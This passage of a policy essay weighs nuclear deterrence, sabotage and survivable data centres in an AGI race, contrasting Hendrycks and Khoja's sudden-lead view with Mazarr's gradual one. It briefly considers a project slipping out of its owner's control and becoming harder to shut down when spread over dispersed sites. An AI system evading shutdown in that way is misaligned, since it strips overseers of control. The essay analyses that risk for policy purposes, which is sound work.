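Whether this can succeed depends heavily on nuclear weapons. One group of analysts argues in Lawfare that nuclear deterrence, not AGI itself, remains the most important element of the AGI race. If each side's second-strike force survives, the side that leads in AI cannot simply dictate terms to the other. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons offer only temporary protection, because a state without comparable AI could not improve its forces fast enough to keep up with its rival's new ways of defeating them.

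Both views make it essential to protect the second-strike force, but they differ over how long a country with weaker AI could keep doing so. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of AGI Rideout, raises the same doubt, arguing that if AI can improve itself at machine speed, riding out the transition may only postpone irrelevance.

Survivability addresses the fear of domination much better than the fear of losing control, because neither resilience nor better submarines would help much against a project whose owner had lost control of it. A rival that fears such a loss of control wants the project to stop or slow down, whoever is ahead. Protecting every data center would make an uncontrolled project harder to stop from outside, and possibly harder for its owner to shut down if it depended on many dispersed sites.

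### Gradual progress or a sudden lead

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. A government that could neither see nor stop its rival's project might assume the worst and attack whatever it could still reach. Mazarr would answer that such a government has little reason to panic, because no single project is likely to give anyone control over everyone else.

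He expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps" and AI to advance at different speeds in different fields. He thinks biology and military strategy are too complicated for intelligence alone to produce quick results. Discoveries need testing and new weapons need factories, so it might take years to turn a lead in AI into a lead in power. In the meantime, the other side could catch up or find a defense.

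The best strategy depends on whether automated research could turn a lead of months into an insurmountable one, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. They quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", and argue that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this.

| | AI advances gradually and unevenly | One state gains a sudden, decisive lead |
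|---|---|---|
| States rely on sabotage | They risk war over projects that would not have given anyone dominance | They may be able to stop the leader, if they notice in time |
| States make their AI survivable | Attacks gain little, and the follower has time to adapt | The leader's project is safe too, so its rivals must submit or fight a wider war |

The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. AI's hacking ability rose very suddenly in the British institute's tests, but openly available models were only months behind the best, so sudden progress did not produce a lasting lead. People still directed AI research at the time, however, and if the forecasts of fully automated research in 2027 are right, this evidence may soon be a poor guide.

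Mazarr's point about factories will probably hold longer for missiles and submarines than for software. A state with much better AI could use new cyberweapons at once, while a system for tracking submarines would need sensors across oceans. A sudden lead in research could therefore bring an immediate advantage in hacking and a slower one in most other weapons. The delay in other weapons would give the state that is behind some time to protect its nuclear forces, starting with the computers that control them.

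Stability depends on leaders' beliefs as much as on the technology. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expect a sudden advantage may act dangerously even if they are mistaken. He also accepts that his assessment would change if there were a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence. An intelligence recursion would be the most likely such threshold.

A government that cannot tell which future it faces might want both protection against attack and a way to stop a runaway project. An off-switch could provide both, if one can be made to work. It would be easier to build into new chips than to add to old ones. A rival will also find it easier to obtain inspections and switches while the data centers are still vulnerable, because their owner has less reason to agree once they are protected.
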